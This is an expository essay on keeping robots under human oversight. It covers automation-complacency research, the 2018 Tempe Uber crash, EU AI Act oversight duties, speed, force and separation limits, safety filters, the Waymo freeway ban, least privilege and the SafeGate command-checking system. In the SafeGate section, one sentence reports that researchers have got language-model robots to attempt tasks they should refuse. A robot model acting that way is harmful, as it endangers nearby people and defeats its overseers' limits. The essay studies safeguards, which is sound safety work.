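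In a second experiment, 30 students did the hard version with two classifiers that were equally good at telling the items apart. One weighed mistakes as the students' scoring did. The other gave catching defects priority over almost everything else, so it also flagged 65 per cent of the intact items. The students' measured share was 43 per cent with the first and 85 per cent with the second. The model had predicted a rise from 12 to 73 per cent. A person therefore has more to contribute when the machine weighs mistakes differently than they do, even if it is better at telling the items apart.

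The students also rated their own contribution from 1 to 7. In the second experiment, they gave themselves an average of 2.3 with the first classifier and 4.2 with the overcautious one. Across the six conditions in the two experiments, average ratings correlated with measured shares at 0.94. Douer and Meyer conclude that people judged their contribution quite accurately. But because they rescaled the ratings before comparing them, the correlation shows that people knew when they were contributing more, not that they could have named the percentage. The ratings depended most on how good the students thought the classifier was. An operator who misjudges a robot may therefore also misjudge her own part in what it does.

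### Watching a machine that rarely fails

The students had to answer for every item. People who supervise robots often have nothing to do for an hour and then must act quickly, which is much harder to do well.

An analysis published in 2014 pooled results from 18 experiments on automation, in settings that included aviation and process control. It ranked the conditions within each experiment by how much of the task was automated and compared that order with how well people did. While the automation worked, more of it went with better performance (a correlation of +0.51, on a scale from –1 to +1). When it broke down and people had to do the task by hand, more automation went with worse performance (–0.34) and less awareness of the situation (–0.29).

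The trade-off was steeper in six experiments where the machine went from analysing information to choosing the action. The correlations were +0.68 for routine work and –0.90 for taking over after a breakdown, though the second figure appears to come from only two of the six experiments. This is plausibly because people who choose the actions themselves keep their picture of the situation up to date. The biggest gain in routine performance and the biggest loss of awareness came from an experiment by Li, Wickens and colleagues, apparently one in which people controlled a simulated robotic arm.

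These findings are less certain than their decimal places make them look. Most of the participants were students, and the analysis used rank orders because few of the original papers reported effect sizes. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such data can predict performance in a reasonably complex workplace, where they think behaviour differs in kind from behaviour in simple systems. Their doubt is a good reason not to apply the figures to a particular hospital or bomb squad. The direction of the effect is still worth taking seriously, because we would expect it in people who are out of practice.

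More recent evidence comes from cars that steer and control their own speed while the driver is supposed to watch the road. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, combined 41 studies, 19 on real roads and 22 in simulators, with 1,482 participants in total. With the automation on, drivers looked at the road less and at other things more. The difference was about half a standard deviation, a medium-sized effect, and Vasta and Biondi found no sign that selective publication had inflated it.

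Drivers were also slightly more likely to do other things, such as use a phone, but this result came mainly from three simulator samples. The road studies together showed no clear difference. There was also no overall difference in mental workload between supervising and driving, so supervision doesn't seem to give drivers much of a rest, even though they watch the road less. Vasta and Biondi suggest that some drivers get bored and look for stimulation elsewhere, and that experienced users may be more prone to this.

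### The death in Tempe

The 2018 crash that killed Elaine Herzberg shows what this can lead to. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is a US agency that investigates accidents without assigning legal blame. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the sequence of events from the car's data and video.

Uber was testing a modified Volvo on a fixed loop through Tempe, Arizona. At 9:58 on a March evening, the car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes, with one operator behind the wheel. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crossing. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 100 metres away. It classified her first as a vehicle and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and it never predicted her path correctly.

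With 1.2 seconds left, the system determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it not to brake hard when braking could soften a crash but not prevent it, and relied on the operator instead. She had looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up again about one second before. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

The operator had a steering wheel and brakes, the authority to use them and a lit road in front of her, and the NTSB ruled out inexperience and fatigue as factors. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It concluded that her phone had distracted her throughout the trip, and named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

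The investigators also called prolonged distraction a typical effect of complacency about automation, and found that Uber had done too little to prevent it. The company had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It could review video of its operators but rarely did. During tests, it switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them. The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors, along with Arizona's weak supervision of testing and Herzberg's crossing where she did while impaired by drugs.

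Only the operator faced criminal charges, as prosecutors had declined to charge Uber. They first charged her with negligent homicide, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). The prosecution argued that watching the road was her one job. Her lawyers countered that she had been looking at a messaging program for Uber staff on her work phone, while a television show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. They also argued that a crash was bound to happen once Uber left her alone in the car.

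The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this pattern of blame a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. Elish is concerned with people who had only limited control over the machine's behaviour. Douer and Meyer use the term for operators whom designers keep in the loop to handle surprises that nobody in that position could handle.

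The Tempe crash fits the idea only in part. The operator could probably have prevented the death, and it is hard to say that she did nothing wrong. Uber also faced consequences, as Arizona's governor barred it from further testing in the state. But the company chose how many people sat in the car, whether anyone checked on them and whether the Volvo's own brakes could act as a backup. Those decisions made a foreseeable lapse much more dangerous, yet only the operator received a criminal penalty.

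Uber's changes after the crash addressed human control more directly than the prosecution did. The company put a second operator back in the car, began monitoring operators' attention in real time, and left Volvo's warning and braking systems available while the car drove itself.

### When too little autonomy makes control worse

In *Beyond Asimov* (2009), Robin Murphy, who works on rescue robots, and David Woods, who studies how people work with automation, propose three laws of responsible robotics to replace Asimov's fictional ones. The paper gives a reason to doubt that a robot should have as little autonomy as possible, a conclusion that people who worry about robots acting alone often reach.

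1. Humans may not deploy a robot unless the whole system of people and robot meets the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics.
2. A robot must respond to humans as appropriate for their roles.
3. A robot must have enough autonomy to protect its own existence, as long as this allows a smooth transfer of control and is consistent with the first two laws.

Like the Principles of Robotics, the first law places the duty on whoever deploys the robot. Under the second, for example, a hospital robot should not take the same orders from a passing visitor as from a surgeon. The third law is hard to reconcile with minimal autonomy.

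A tracked robot climbing a staircase under remote control may lose its radio link. If it depends on its operator for everything, it may then carry on with its last command or lose power and slide down onto someone. With a little autonomy, it can brake, keep its balance and perhaps back down to where the signal was good, so that it is stable when the operator regains control. A strict ban on independent action would leave nobody in control while the link is down.

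Handing control from robot to human has similar requirements. The person needs a warning and a quick way to see what is going on, and the robot has to keep the situation safe while she catches up. The car in Tempe had a great deal of autonomy for ordinary driving but almost none for managing a handover. At its speed, it covered about 21 metres in the final 1.2 seconds.

This objection shows that less autonomy is not always safer, but most of the case for human direction still holds. Braking, holding still and backing away are modest abilities, and a robot can have all of them while a person still chooses its goals and approves anything risky. The pooled experiments also suggest a drawback to giving robots much more autonomy than this, because people recovered worst from failures when the machine had been choosing the actions.

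Stopping is usually safe for a courier robot in a corridor, but not for a drone in mid-air or a vehicle on a railway crossing. A robot that jerks backwards to avoid falling off a ledge could hit the person behind it. Murphy and Woods address this risk by ranking self-protection last, below the safety of the people involved, but an engineer still has to work out which movement is safe in each place.

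### One person and many robots

Companies rarely want to pay one supervisor for every robot. Fan-out, a common estimate of how many robots one person can handle, compares how long a robot can work unattended with how long it needs attention. If each robot runs for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help, one operator can in theory look after ten.

That figure assumes that no two robots need help at the same time. If each of the ten instead needs help 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others, at least two will need it at once about 26 per cent of the time. The wait matters little when a floor cleaner is stuck under a chair but a lot when a robot is holding a patient's arm. Robots also tend to fail together, because one network fault or bad software update can affect all of them at once. The operator also loses time whenever she switches robots, since she has to work out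 where the next one is and what it was trying to do.

A robot that asks for help when it is unsure makes better use of a supervisor's time than one she has to watch continuously. Designers can build such a robot by having it score several possible actions and ask whenever more than one remains plausible. They can set the threshold for asking by testing the robot on past cases. A low threshold produces the flood of questions that Sinha and colleagues warn about, but raising it leaves more mistakes unreported.

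The harder problem is a robot that assigns high confidence to a wrong judgment, because it will not request help. Designers can sometimes use other signs of error. In Tempe, the system changed its classification of the same woman several times in under six seconds, which was evidence that its classifications were unreliable. A cautious design could have slowed the car at that point and alerted the operator.

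How an operator answers a robot's question also depends on what she can see. If a courier robot reports a blocked corridor and proposes another route, she can judge the proposal properly with a live picture and a map. If she has only the robot's message, she will probably approve nearly every proposal, and her share of responsibility on Douer and Meyer's measure will be close to zero.

### What European law asks for

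Article 14 of the EU's AI Act turns several of these requirements into legal duties. It requires providers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit the risks, the system's level of autonomy and the setting. The provider builds them into the system or identifies them for the organisation that will use it.

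The people who oversee the system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand its abilities and limits and to notice when it malfunctions. They must be able to interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar. The Article also requires that they can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

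These rules are weakest on attention. A supervisor who knows all about automation bias may still look away after three uneventful hours, and Article 14 sets no limit on how long she may watch or how many robots she may supervise. It also doesn't specify how many seconds of warning she should get. Companies will have to settle these details through technical standards and their own testing.

Some robots will be high-risk because the Act lists their use, such as acting as a safety component in running an electricity network. Others will be high-risk because their AI is part of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment under certain EU laws, as many surgical robots do. Containing AI is not enough on its own to make a robot high-risk. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes.

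The duties were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for the regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Article 14 therefore doesn't yet require any robot maker to provide a stop button, although Europe's older machinery rules already require an emergency stop on most machines.

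## Limits on where and how a robot moves

Limits on a robot's movement should protect people even when nobody notices the danger or reaches the emergency stop button. They range from hard limits, such as a steel block, to soft ones, such as a written statement of the roads and weather in which a machine may drive. Softer limits are easier to adjust, but they depend on more sensors, software and people working properly.

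### Stops and fences

A robot arm on a fixed base can only hit things within its reach. Engineers can shrink that reach with mechanical stops, which are solid blocks that keep a joint from turning past a set point. *Vision and RTLS Safety Implementation in an Experimental Human—Robot Collaboration Scenario* describes them as a way to prevent damage during a fault. They suit this purpose because they need no power or working software. A stop can still fail if someone fits it in the wrong place or the arm hits it hard enough to break it. Stops also don't protect against objects that the arm drops or throws.

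A fence keeps people out of the space the arm can still reach. Its gate usually has an interlock that stops the robot when the gate opens. This works well in normal production, but people sometimes have to go inside. OSHA's *Industrial Robots and Robot System Safety*, a manual from the US workplace safety agency, cites studies in Sweden and Japan indicating that many robot accidents happen during programming, testing, setup or repair. A worker teaching an arm its path may stand beside it with the usual safeguards switched off. In one typical accident, a maintenance worker was servicing an assembly robot when a colleague accidentally tripped the power switch, and the arm struck the worker's hand. Workers are therefore supposed to lock the power off before a repair.

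### Software limits on position and speed

A software limit restricts a robot arm's movement as a mechanical stop does, but without a physical barrier. The controller compares the arm's position and speed with set values and stops the arm if it exceeds them. An engineer can change the permitted space in minutes, or program it to change while the robot works, for example by closing off half a bench while a person loads it.

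The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, from the International Organization for Standardization. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compared its 2011 and 2025 editions in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* and found that the new one contains much more about software limits and speed monitoring. They think this may reflect a shift from physical stops to limits that software monitors.

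Ordinary software is not reliable enough to enforce these limits. Engineers call a function "safety-rated" when they have estimated how often it will fail dangerously and shown that the rate is low enough. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites a Siemens emergency-stop design with about seven dangerous failures per billion hours, or one in roughly 15,000 years of continuous use. The 2025 standard is less strict for small, slow robots, which have a moving arm of at most 10 kg, a force of at most 50 newtons (about the weight of a 5 kg bag) and a top speed of 250 millimetres a second.

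A low failure rate doesn't help if the settings are wrong. If someone fits a longer tool and forgets to enter its length, the controller may keep the wrist inside the boundary while the tip of the tool sticks out. Someone could also change the limits by accident, or break in over a network and change them on purpose. The new edition therefore requires manufacturers to assess cyber threats and provides for checksums, which are short codes used to detect changes to safety settings.

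### Limits on force

Force limits allow a robot to touch people, as long as the contact is too gentle to injure them. The controller enforces them by restricting the arm's speed and force. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes how a limit on the energy of a collision becomes a speed limit. The calculation treats the body part as a spring of stiffness $k$ that can bear a force $F_{\max}$:

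$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{k\,\mu}}, \qquad \mu = \frac{m_r m_h}{m_r + m_h}$$

Here $m_r$ and $m_h$ are the effective masses of the robot and the body part, meaning the mass each brings to the collision. Suppose a body part can bear 100 newtons and has a stiffness of 50,000 newtons per metre, and the effective masses are 6 kg and 3 kg. Then $\mu$ is 2 kg and the arm may move at up to about 0.32 metres a second, far slower than walking pace.

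This calculation assumes that the person can recoil. IBF Solutions, a machine safety consultancy, distinguishes contact that pushes someone away from contact that clamps a hand against a surface. A clamped hand cannot escape, so the force on it can keep building. The tool matters too, because a speed harmless with a rubber gripper may injure someone with a blade. ISO (2025) has dropped the term "collaborative robot" from the part of the standard on installing robots, on the grounds that only a whole application, including its tool and task, can be shown to be safe around people.

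A robot can injure someone without its arm touching them. In *Considering human/machine interactions*, Lesage analysed a robot that takes parts from a worker and hands them back. One hazard was that the robot might let go of a part before anyone had a firm hold on it. A dropped heavy casting can break a foot even if the arm never exceeds its force limit.

### How far apart a person and a robot must be

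If contact would be dangerous and a fence is impractical, the robot can slow down as people approach and stop before they reach it. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a laser scanner that monitors two zones around an arm. The arm runs at full speed when both zones are empty and stops when someone enters the inner one. When someone is only in the outer zone, the arm's speed depends on their distance. For example, if the inner zone ends at 1 metre and the outer one at 2 metres, the arm runs at half speed when a person is 1.5 metres away.

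The inner zone has to be at least as large as the protective separation distance, the smallest gap from which the robot can still stop before it touches anyone. The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that work near people. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 absorbed most of that document and covers the separation distance in an annex that is a binding part of the standard. In the specification's notation,

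$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

Suppose a person walks towards an arm at 1.6 metres a second while the arm moves towards them at 1 metre a second. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then takes 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop.

| Term | What it covers | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| $S_h$ | The person's travel while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 |
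| $S_r$ | The robot's travel while it reacts | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| $S_s$ | The robot's travel while it brakes | Given | 0.15 |
| $C + Z_d + Z_r$ | How far a person can reach before the sensor detects them, plus errors in measuring where the person and the robot are | Given | 0.15 |
| $S_p$ | Protective separation distance | Sum | **1.04** |

More than half of the distance comes from the person's movement, so a robot that stops sooner needs less space mainly because the person has less time to walk. An arm moving at half the speed and braking equally hard would need only about 0.64 metres.

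*Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives 1.6 metres a second, a brisk walk, as the speed to assume when a person's speed isn't measured. If the person were running at 3 metres a second, the required distance in the example would rise to 1.6 metres, so a zone of 1.04 metres would be too small.

Heat, heavier loads, wear and dirty sensors can also alter how quickly a robot detects people and stops, according to *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026). In one of its examples, the required distance is 1.90 metres under the original detection and stopping figures, but 2.86 metres under the conditions of the day. A robot 2 metres from a person therefore seems to have 10 centimetres to spare but is 86 centimetres too close. An installer who measures the stopping distance once, with a new robot and a clean scanner, may set the zone too small for later use.

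### Why legged robots strain these rules

All of these distances depend on the robot being able to stop safely. The simplest way to stop an arm on a fixed base is to cut its power, and the arm then comes to rest and stays there. Ding and colleagues at Siemens point out that a walking robot without power falls over, possibly onto the person it was stopping for. To stop safely, it has to keep balancing, which takes power and working software.

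One team built a test cell around a Unitree G1, a two-legged robot that carried a small cube around a space of 3 by 1.5 metres. A light curtain, a set of beams that detects anything crossing it, guarded the open side. Engineers know how to calculate failure rates for the curtain and the safety controller. But the last step, bringing the robot to a balanced standstill, relies on the G1's own balancing software, and nobody has established how often that software fails. The team therefore could not certify the system as a whole.

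The G1 took between 0.3 and 1 second to stop. The time depends partly on its stride, because a robot with one foot in the air has to put it down before it can stand still. Stopping more abruptly can make the robot fall. Ding and colleagues put the worst-case response of the whole system at about 1.1 seconds, during which a person could walk 1.76 metres. That is more than the width of the cell, even before adding the robot's own movement and the margins.

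The 1.1-second figure also depends on the wireless stop signal arriving as quickly as usual. The safety system tolerates delays of up to 192 milliseconds, which would bring the total to nearly 1.3 seconds. When the team cut the connection in four ways, three times each, the robot stayed upright every time and stood still within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. These results are encouraging, but twelve trials are too few to rule out an occasional fall.

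Existing standards largely leave out robots that must actively balance. IEEE (2025), an engineering association, found that most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed or stable without active balancing. A proposal for a new standard, published by the British standards body BSI, states that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes self-balancing robots and that ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot moving around.

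ISO is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that could become unstable without power, whether they have legs or wheels. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* by Novanta, a company that takes part in the working group. ISO lists the text as a committee draft under consultation, an early stage. The draft applies only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, not in homes. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction of travel are entirely under an operator's control, so some remotely driven humanoids would fall outside it.

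### Filtering an operator's commands

A safety filter checks a robot's commands while the robot is running and blocks or alters any outside set limits. The commands can come from software or from a person. In *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching*, Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested a filter on a teleoperated G1 humanoid. The operator had to work an electrical switch without touching the one next to it.

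The operator wore a virtual-reality headset, and the standing robot's arms copied the operator's movements. A rigid tool on the robot's right wrist pushed the switch. Beforehand, software used pictures from the robot's head camera to draw an imaginary box around each switch and each nearby stretch of wall. The operator then chose a target. The filter ignored the target's box so that the tool could reach the target, and kept the tool at least 5 centimetres from the other boxes.

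About 50 times a second, the filter checked the operator's next command against those boxes. If $h$ is the distance left before the tool reaches the 5-centimetre margin, each command had to satisfy

$$h_{\text{next}} \ge (1 - 0.35)\,h_{\text{now}}$$

Each step could therefore cover at most 35 per cent of the remaining distance. With 10 centimetres left, the tool could advance by up to 3.5 centimetres in one step and about 2.3 in the next, so it slowed as it approached the margin. Engineers call this kind of rule a control barrier function. The filter let through commands that obeyed the rule and replaced any other command with the closest command that obeyed it. If the operator kept pushing at the margin, the arm went back to its starting position and waited until the operator restarted it.

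One operator completed 12 rounds with the robot in two standing positions. In each round, the operator first tried to work the target switch, then deliberately moved the tool towards the wrong one. The robot worked the target switch in 10 rounds and never touched the wrong one. Both failures came after the operator had changed targets, and the operator attributed them to the limited reach of the single tool.

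The filter sent the arm back automatically in 11 rounds. In the remaining round, the tool slipped past the edge of a box, where the software could no longer calculate its limits, and the arm froze for 61 seconds until the operator sent it back. Freezing is usually better than carrying on, but it could be a problem beside live equipment, unlike the unpowered switches in the test.

In simulation, the robot had a different task, pressing a button with its index finger. Liu and colleagues tested three positions of the button panel with each of three scripted sets of commands, two of which included awkward movements. Without a filter, the robot pressed the button in all nine runs, but in four of them it touched something it should not have. With the full filter, it completed all nine safely. That filter had two rules that the real robot's version lacked, one on which part of the hand could touch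 the button and one on how the finger could move. Without either rule, the robot completed only six of the nine runs safely.

These samples are very small. If the real robot touched the wrong switch in one round in ten, it would still have about a 28 per cent chance of completing 12 rounds without a wrong touch. Liu and colleagues also did not test the real robot without the filter, so nobody knows how many wrong touches the filter prevented. The simulated runs compare results with and without the filter, but they used commands chosen to cause trouble and gave the filter the panel's exact position. They show that the filter can correct certain mistakes, but not how often it would need to.

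The filter also does not check the operator's choice of target. If an operator selects the wrong switch, by mistake or on purpose, the filter will let the robot reach it. Preventing that would require a filter on tasks or instructions, which is a different kind of limit.

Engineers can apply the same mathematics to separation distances. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes a filter that predicts the smallest gap between a person and a robot during the time the robot would need to brake. Checking only the current gap is not enough, because the two may keep getting closer after braking begins.

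### Map boundaries and operational domains

Operators can keep a robot within part of a city without a physical fence by drawing a boundary on a digital map. The robot's software then rejects any route that crosses the line. This fails if the robot's estimate of its position is wrong or the map is out of date. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) uses such boundaries in its permits for driverless cars. In November 2025, it let the robotaxi company Waymo operate throughout the San Francisco Bay Area and nearly all of Southern California, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. Under newer rules described in California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, emergency officials can also mark out an area that a company's cars must leave or avoid within two minutes.

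An operational domain covers the conditions under which a robot should work, such as speed, weather and the people present, as well as its map boundary. Waymo's first California permit for testing without a safety driver, in 2018, covered city streets, rural roads and highways with speed limits of up to 65 miles an hour, by day and by night (Automotive Fleet, *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, 2018). A car can look up a speed limit on a map, but it has to judge during the drive whether the fog has become too thick. No single device enforces all these conditions, so the car has to recognise when it is about to leave its domain and then do something safe, such as pull over.

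Specifying a robot's domain is also difficult. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop with six British regulatory and assurance bodies. One challenge identified there was making sure that the stated domain, including its boundaries, is complete and correct. Another was that people reuse robots for tasks beyond their original safety limits.

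On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state, calling them an "imminent hazard" to public safety (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). On 5 November, three of the company's cars had driven into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another had tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. Waymo said the Route 101 incidents involved no injuries or collisions. It continued to operate on ordinary streets but also suspended freeway rides in other states.

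Earlier attempts to fix the problem had failed. Waymo had recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June over similar incidents, and according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the DMV said the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and corrective action. Around 6 November, Waymo also restricted where its cars operated to reduce their exposure to freeway closures, but three days later three more cars drove through stretches of road marked off with cones, as reported in Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). The cars rely on detailed maps made in advance, and a crew can close a lane faster than anyone can update a map. The car then has to interpret the cones, barriers and hand signals in front of it. Remote staff can help if it can't, but not always quickly enough at freeway speed.

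The DMV's ban avoids this difficulty. Waymo's cars had struggled to recognise a closed lane, but any car with a map can tell whether a road is a freeway. The ban is a cruder limit, since it also rules out journeys on open freeways that the cars might have handled well. Waymo claims 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). If that holds on freeways, the ban could lead to some extra injuries among passengers who travel with human drivers instead. But the figure covers all of Waymo's driverless miles with passengers, so it is weak evidence of the risk to a road crew working behind cones. Waymo may still test on freeways with a trained specialist at the wheel. The DMV will consider lifting the ban once Waymo provides evidence that its driverless cars can detect construction zones and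 emergency vehicles and respond to them properly.

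## Limits on what a robot knows and which tasks it accepts

Limits on motion can keep a robot's hand away from people, but they apply regardless of what the hand is doing or why. The filter in the electrical-switching test, for example, could not stop an operator who had selected the wrong switch. To prevent that kind of mistake, engineers have to limit which tasks the robot accepts. Keeping some kinds of knowledge from a robot does not prevent harm, although some people want to limit what it knows because they reason that it can't do harm it knows nothing about.

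### Facts, skills and access

What a kitchen robot "knows" could mean the facts and concepts it can use, such as that blades cut and that toddlers grab things. It could also mean the skills it has learned, such as slicing a carrot, or the data and systems it can reach, such as the hallway camera, the family's shopping account and the electronic lock on the front door.

Limiting what a robot knows can make it more dangerous. Gripping a knife handle takes much the same movement as gripping a wooden spoon, so a robot that doesn't know knives are sharp could still pick one up and might hand it to a child blade first. To avoid hurting people, a robot needs many of the same facts that someone would need to hurt them. A kitchen robot can safely go without some facts, such as how to make a bomb, but these are exceptions.

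Removing a robot's skills helps more, though its remaining skills can still cause similar injuries. A robot that can't slice won't cut anyone while making a salad, but if it can carry cutlery, it can still drop a knife on someone's foot.

Access is the easiest to restrict precisely, because it depends on accounts, passwords and network connections. A robot without the code for the front door cannot unlock it for a stranger, however much it knows about locks. But restricting access doesn't limit what the robot can do with its arms, such as taking a knife off the counter.

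### Cannot, has not learned to, or must refuse

A robot may leave a task undone because it is unable to do it, because it never learned how, or because its software blocks it. These limits can look the same from the outside, but they differ in how easily someone could undo them.

| Why the robot doesn't do the task | Kitchen example | What would undo it |
|---|---|---|
| It cannot | The gripper is too weak to hold a knife | A stronger gripper |
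| It has not learned to | Nobody has trained it to cut food | More training, or a downloaded skill |
| It must refuse | The software rejects requests to take a knife to a child | A changed setting, or a request that the software misreads |

Physical inability is the hardest of these limits to reverse, but also the crudest. A gripper that can hold a knife firmly enough to chop parsley can also hold it firmly enough to stab someone, so the hardware can only prevent both or neither.

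A robot's lack of a skill is a less dependable limit than it looks. A robot vacuum does nothing if someone asks it to slice bread, but a robot with arms and a general model may attempt it and do it badly. It may also succeed by combining skills it learned separately, such as gripping, lifting and pressing down.

A refusal, unlike an inability, can depend on the circumstances. A robot can cut carrots with a knife but refuse to carry it into the nursery. However, its software has to recognise the situation correctly every time. A sensible designer would therefore make the robot unable to do anything it never needs to do, and use refusals only for tasks that are sometimes dangerous.

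### Least privilege

Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* sets out design principles for computers that many people share. Under one of these, the principle of least privilege, every program and every user has only the privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or error. It also makes misuse easier to investigate, because fewer programs could have been responsible.

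While the kitchen robot makes soup, it needs the kitchen camera, the hob controls and one knife, but not the bedroom camera or the front-door lock. Its access should end when the job does, so that a software fault during the night can't light a burner.

Ending access is harder for a robot than for an ordinary computer, where an administrator can revoke access to a file instantly. If a robot is holding a knife when its permission to do a task ends, it still needs permission to move long enough to put the knife down somewhere safe.

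Least privilege is also harder to apply to more general robots. An installer can set a hospital delivery robot's access once, because it runs the same errand every day. A robot that takes any instruction gets a new job every few minutes, and something has to work out what access each one requires. If the same software plans the job and grants the access, an error in the plan will probably lead to the wrong permissions. Least privilege also offers little protection when the job requires a dangerous object, such as a knife for chopping onions.

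Saltzer and Schroeder also recommend fail-safe defaults, which means listing what the system permits and refusing everything else, rather than listing what it forbids and allowing the rest. Either list will contain mistakes. The owner discovers that a chore is missing from the permitted list as soon as the robot refuses to do it, but nobody may notice that a hazard is missing from the forbidden list until the robot hurts someone.

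### Hardware, menus and training

The most dependable way to exclude a task is to build a machine that can't do it. A bread slicer moves its blade along one line behind a guard, so no instruction could make it carry the blade into another room. But a household that relied on such machines would need a separate one for every job.

Software can restrict a robot to a fixed list of permitted actions. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes early language-driven robots that worked this way. Programmers gave the robot a library of skills, such as moving to a named place or grabbing a named object. A language model then turned a request like "bring me a bottle of water from the kitchen" into a sequence of those skills. The model could misinterpret the request, but it couldn't add skills to the library.

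A small menu can allow a very large number of plans. Ten actions that each apply to any of 20 objects or places give 200 possible steps and 320 billion (200⁵) possible five-step plans. Entries that are reasonable on their own, such as "grab", "knife", "move to" and "nursery", can combine into a dangerous plan. To keep the menu narrow, a designer has to restrict the objects and places for each action, and sometimes the order of the steps. Many newer robots have no menu, because one model turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements.

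Engineers can also train a robot on only one task. This limits the robot's skills but doesn't teach it to recognise other tasks. A network trained only to fold towels may keep producing folding movements when a cat is lying on the table, unless its designers add a way to detect unfamiliar things.

### One command through SafeGate

The remaining approach is to keep a general model and put checks around it. Researchers have got robots that run on language models to attempt tasks they should refuse, so relying on the model's own judgement is risky. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeGate, a system that examines each command before the robot plans anything. One sample command is "bring the hot coffee to my daughter", which a user might give without telling the robot how old the daughter is.

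A language model first looks for hazards. It receives the command, a description of the room and the robot's abilities, and whatever the system knows about the people there. It considers the task on its own, then the surroundings, then the person the robot is serving. At each level it checks for four kinds of hazard, making 12 combinations in all: physical injury, psychological harm such as fright or loss of privacy, demands beyond the robot's abilities, and dangerous after-effects, such as an object left where someone will trip over it. For the coffee, it should find the risk of a burn and perhaps a rug on the route. It should also report that the daughter's age is missing, because it is instructed to flag unknown facts about people rather than assume they are harmless.

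The software then matches each hazard to a template in a library. Obi and colleagues wrote the first templates themselves, drawing on ISO 13482, the safety standard for personal care robots. A template for hot drinks would contain conditions that prevent burns, with blanks for the particular cup and person.

The language model does not make the decision. A fixed set of rules does, and the first rule that applies settles the matter:

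1. Reject the command if it involves a severe hazard that nothing can prevent, such as throwing a knife at someone.
2. Ask the user if it is unclear whether a severe hazard can be prevented.
3. Hold the command if a hazard has no template, until someone writes one.
4. Ask the user if a critical fact is missing.
5. Ask the user if the model has reported a hazard of the highest severity but is unsure about it.
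6. Otherwise, accept the command.

Here SafeGate should reach the fourth rule and ask about the daughter. If she is 30, the analysis runs again and the command will probably pass. If she is two, the model may find no way to prevent the burn, in which case the rules will reject the command.

An accepted command gets a task contract with three kinds of condition. Invariants must hold throughout the task, guards must hold before a particular action, and abort conditions stop the robot immediately. In the coffee task, an invariant might be that the cup stays upright. A guard might be that the daughter is looking at the robot before it hands her the cup, and an abort condition might be that a small child is within a metre of the robot.

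A planner uses the contract to write a sequence of actions. Before the robot moves, the software works through that sequence symbolically, tracking where the robot is, what it is holding, which objects are hot and how close people are. If the plan would break the contract and several attempts to repair it fail, SafeGate rejects the command after all.

Once the robot starts, a monitor checks the guards before each action, the invariants afterwards, and the abort conditions both times. Any violation halts the robot, and the planner cannot override the halt. But the monitor runs these checks only between actions, so if carrying the cup to the living room counts as one action and takes 20 seconds, a child could run up to the robot and away again without the monitor halting it. A separate motion filter would have to protect her.

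### How well SafeGate did

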